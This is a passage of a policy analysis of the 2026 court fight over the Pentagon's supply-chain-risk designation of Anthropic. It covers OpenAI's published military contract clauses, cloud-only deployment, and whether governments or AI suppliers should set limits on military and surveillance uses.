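| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
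| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Early December 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would be inadequate. The Pentagon's intelligence under secretary should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

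Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair hearing. Her best evidence was Michael's four-page memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk was growing because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and it could still choose another supplier.

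The second case went straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It compared "financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the supply of vital technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The September ruling depended on the word "manipulate". As National Law Review explains, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the word does not require a bad motive, so training restrictions into Claude was enough to qualify. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also accepted that the Pentagon could break with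 Anthropic completely rather than review Claude's uses system by system.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, which describe sabotage and malice. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. National Law Review gives examples that support her warning. A software firm that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly criticizes the uncertainty for contractors.

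The rulings on the two statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, but the findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because it refused a contract term, after tolerating its advocacy for years. The appeals court's account is plausible for the decision to stop buying Claude, but it does little to explain the attempt to stop defense contractors from doing any business with the company, which Lin struck down.

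### The position in December 2026

In September, before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Michael said in an interview at a defense technology conference that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk under the second law, Vincent reported. That was correct at the time, and the ruling strengthened his position. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the surviving designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

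Under the designation, contractors may not use the banned products "as part of the performance" of a federal contract, but it is unclear whether this includes, for example, accounting software with Claude built in. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic completely to be safe. If many did, the lawful designation would have much the same effect as the boycott that the government could not defend in court.

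Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek reported. That is hard to believe, because the ruling may cover ordinary software updates.

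Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December. The California case may not be over either, because the government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

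Michael has broadened his complaint. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that weapons makers in the Pentagon's supply chain therefore can't use Claude for their work. The court record shows Anthropic refusing only two uses in its negotiations with the Pentagon. He may have meant the standard terms, which do forbid weapons design and would apply to a contractor without an exception. If so, he has a point about contractors, but that is a different dispute from the one that led to the ban.

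### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI has published more of its contract language for classified networks than any competitor. The contract is weaker than the red lines OpenAI says it has, which are the same two as Anthropic's and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

| Contract language | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|
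| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | Nothing. Anthropic refused this term without its two exceptions |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Almost nothing, because it applies only where another rule already does |
| No taking over of other high-stakes decisions that require human approval "under the same authorities" | Almost nothing, for the same reason |
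| Rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems, under Directive 3000.09 "dtd 25 January 2023" | Possibly a guarantee that the 2023 testing rule will last |
| Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment and named surveillance laws | No new limit on conduct |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Very little, since monitoring under almost any rule is constrained |
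| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | Nothing. That act already restricts the use of troops as police |
| No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" (added in March 2026) | Something, though "consistent with applicable laws" comes first and could weaken it |
| No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data (added in March 2026) | A real limit |

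The last clause matters because American agencies have often bought location records and similar data from brokers without a warrant. The clause bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to track Americans with such data, even where buying it is legal. But it covers only "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst studying a foreign port gave a model every phone record from the area, and some of the phones belonged to American sailors, the Pentagon could say it had not set out to track them.

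The weapons clause is the weakest relative to OpenAI's red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons, and the contract permits them in the same cases.

A clause that restates the law still has some value because it makes a breach of the law a breach of contract too. If OpenAI found out about a breach, it could end the agreement without waiting for a court or inspector general to act. Ordinary federal contracts usually require a company to keep working during a dispute, but the published terms of OpenAI's prototype agreement do not show whether it could stop immediately.

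OpenAI also claims that the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not loosen them later and rely on the new version. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by date, which supports this claim for the testing rules. Its other wording supports the claim much less. "Applicable law" and "Department policy" most naturally mean whatever is in force when the Pentagon acts. The contract cites the surveillance statutes by the years Congress first passed them, and Congress has amended them many times since, so those years do not identify today's versions. The contract could have fixed those rules with one explicit sentence.

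### Cloud-only deployment and the NSA

OpenAI relies heavily on keeping its models in data centers and off "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. This rules out some of the most worrying designs, such as a drone that must recognize and attack a target after the enemy has jammed its radio, because that drone could not reach a model on a server. Cloud hosting also lets OpenAI run its classifiers alongside the model and update them.

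OpenAI goes too far when it concludes that keeping its models in the cloud makes fully autonomous weapons impossible. A model in a data center could choose targets and send their coordinates to aircraft over a working link, with no person checking them. The transmission delay would make this too slow for a dogfight but not for a strike on a parked truck. OpenAI's classifiers or cleared staff might catch such use, depending on what they can see. The company also paraphrases the cloud-only rule rather than quoting the contract, so outsiders can't tell how firmly it binds the Pentagon or how easily an amendment could remove it.

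The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services, though no law requires one. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" their exclusion in March, when the two sides strengthened the surveillance language, but the wording OpenAI published does not include that affirmation.

A separate agreement makes sense for the NSA, because the surveillance clauses would be hardest to apply there. The agency intercepts foreigners' communications and inevitably picks up those of the Americans they talk to. The clauses do not settle whether an analyst may then ask a model to find every message that mentions one of those Americans. A new agreement could allow or prohibit such searches.

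The exclusion is also limited to agencies. The contract has rules for "intelligence activities", so OpenAI evidently expects other parts of the military to do intelligence work with its models. For example, a combatant command's intelligence staff could use them to study an enemy air base without a new agreement.

### What Google and xAI agreed to

Neither Google nor xAI is known to have published its terms for classified networks. In May 2026, the Pentagon said all the agreements were for "lawful operational use", and Hegseth's January order called for that kind of permission in every AI contract, so both companies probably accepted it.

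It is unknown whether they obtained any exceptions. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, but he was bargaining at the time. Days later, OpenAI wrote that several other frontier developers, which it did not name, generally shared its red lines. The Associated Press reported that one of the May agreements requires human oversight of some autonomous missions, but its source did not identify the company.

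If Semafor's report about "model-level restrictions" is right, the two companies also gave up some technical limits for unclassified work. Some Google staff disagree with the Pentagon's approach. A group of Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic.

### Elected officials or suppliers

One argument for letting government set the limits is accountability, since voters can remove a president and members of Congress, while AI executives such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are unelected. Another is that officers need to know before an operation what their tools will do, and they can't plan around several companies' different moral judgments. A third is that rifle makers don't choose the wars their rifles are used in, and few people would want them to.

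A supplier that declines to sell for a particular purpose does not overrule the government, which can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon quickly did. It is also too generous to describe this dispute in terms of "elected government", because the limits Hegseth defended were mostly the executive branch's own policies, which he or the president can change without a vote. Congress has passed no law that defines when an AI system may kill without human approval, and it has left decisions about buying personal data largely to the agencies.

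Suppliers have a stronger argument for limits based on what the model can safely do. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft maker tells the air force how fast a jet can safely fly, and the air force doesn't consider this a veto. The comparison fits autonomous weapons well, since Anthropic had not trained or tested Claude for them.

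It doesn't apply well to surveillance. A model that compiled accurate profiles of millions of Americans would be working as designed, and Anthropic's main objection is that the law permits too much. Many people share that view, and the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a brief supporting the company. But it is a political judgment, and another company's executives could make the opposite one. They could also drop the objection without telling the public if a large contract depended on it.

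The two refusals therefore deserve different treatment. If a limit is based on reliability, the contract could set a maximum error rate and end the limit once a model meets it. Congress should decide the limits on surveillance, and until it does, a company that refuses to take part does less harm than one the government forces to help. But one company's refusal gives the public little protection when others will sign.

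### What the dispute settles about training

None of the published clauses specifies how a company must train a model for the Pentagon or requires anyone to test the result. Even under a contract that permits use "for all lawful purposes," Claude or ChatGPT may decline a lawful request because of its training, and the permission does not help the user until someone changes the weights. A demand for unrestricted use can therefore become a demand for fine-tuning. The disputed request that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates" suggests that the Pentagon understood this.

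The D.C. Circuit has added legal pressure in the same direction. If training a model to refuse requests can count as manipulating it, the Pentagon has a possible case against every frontier developer, since they all do this. OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic was, because it promises to run classifiers that could block the military's requests, whereas the monitor on Claude Gov could only record scores. The government has no reason to use this power against a supplier it likes, but a developer that wants to keep its contract now has a reason to remove refusals that an official finds annoying.

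The ruling might lead a cautious developer to give the Pentagon a full list of what each government version of its model will refuse and how it was trained to do so, to avoid any suggestion of hidden manipulation. This would be a good effect because the Pentagon would know more about the model, although no civilian authority would learn more.

Government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing on 30 July while arguing that the Pentagon had to be able to trust its supplier, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. If nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave, the Pentagon has the same problem with Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and replacing one supplier with three others does not solve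 it. Testing every fine-tuned copy, whoever supplies it, would be a better approach.
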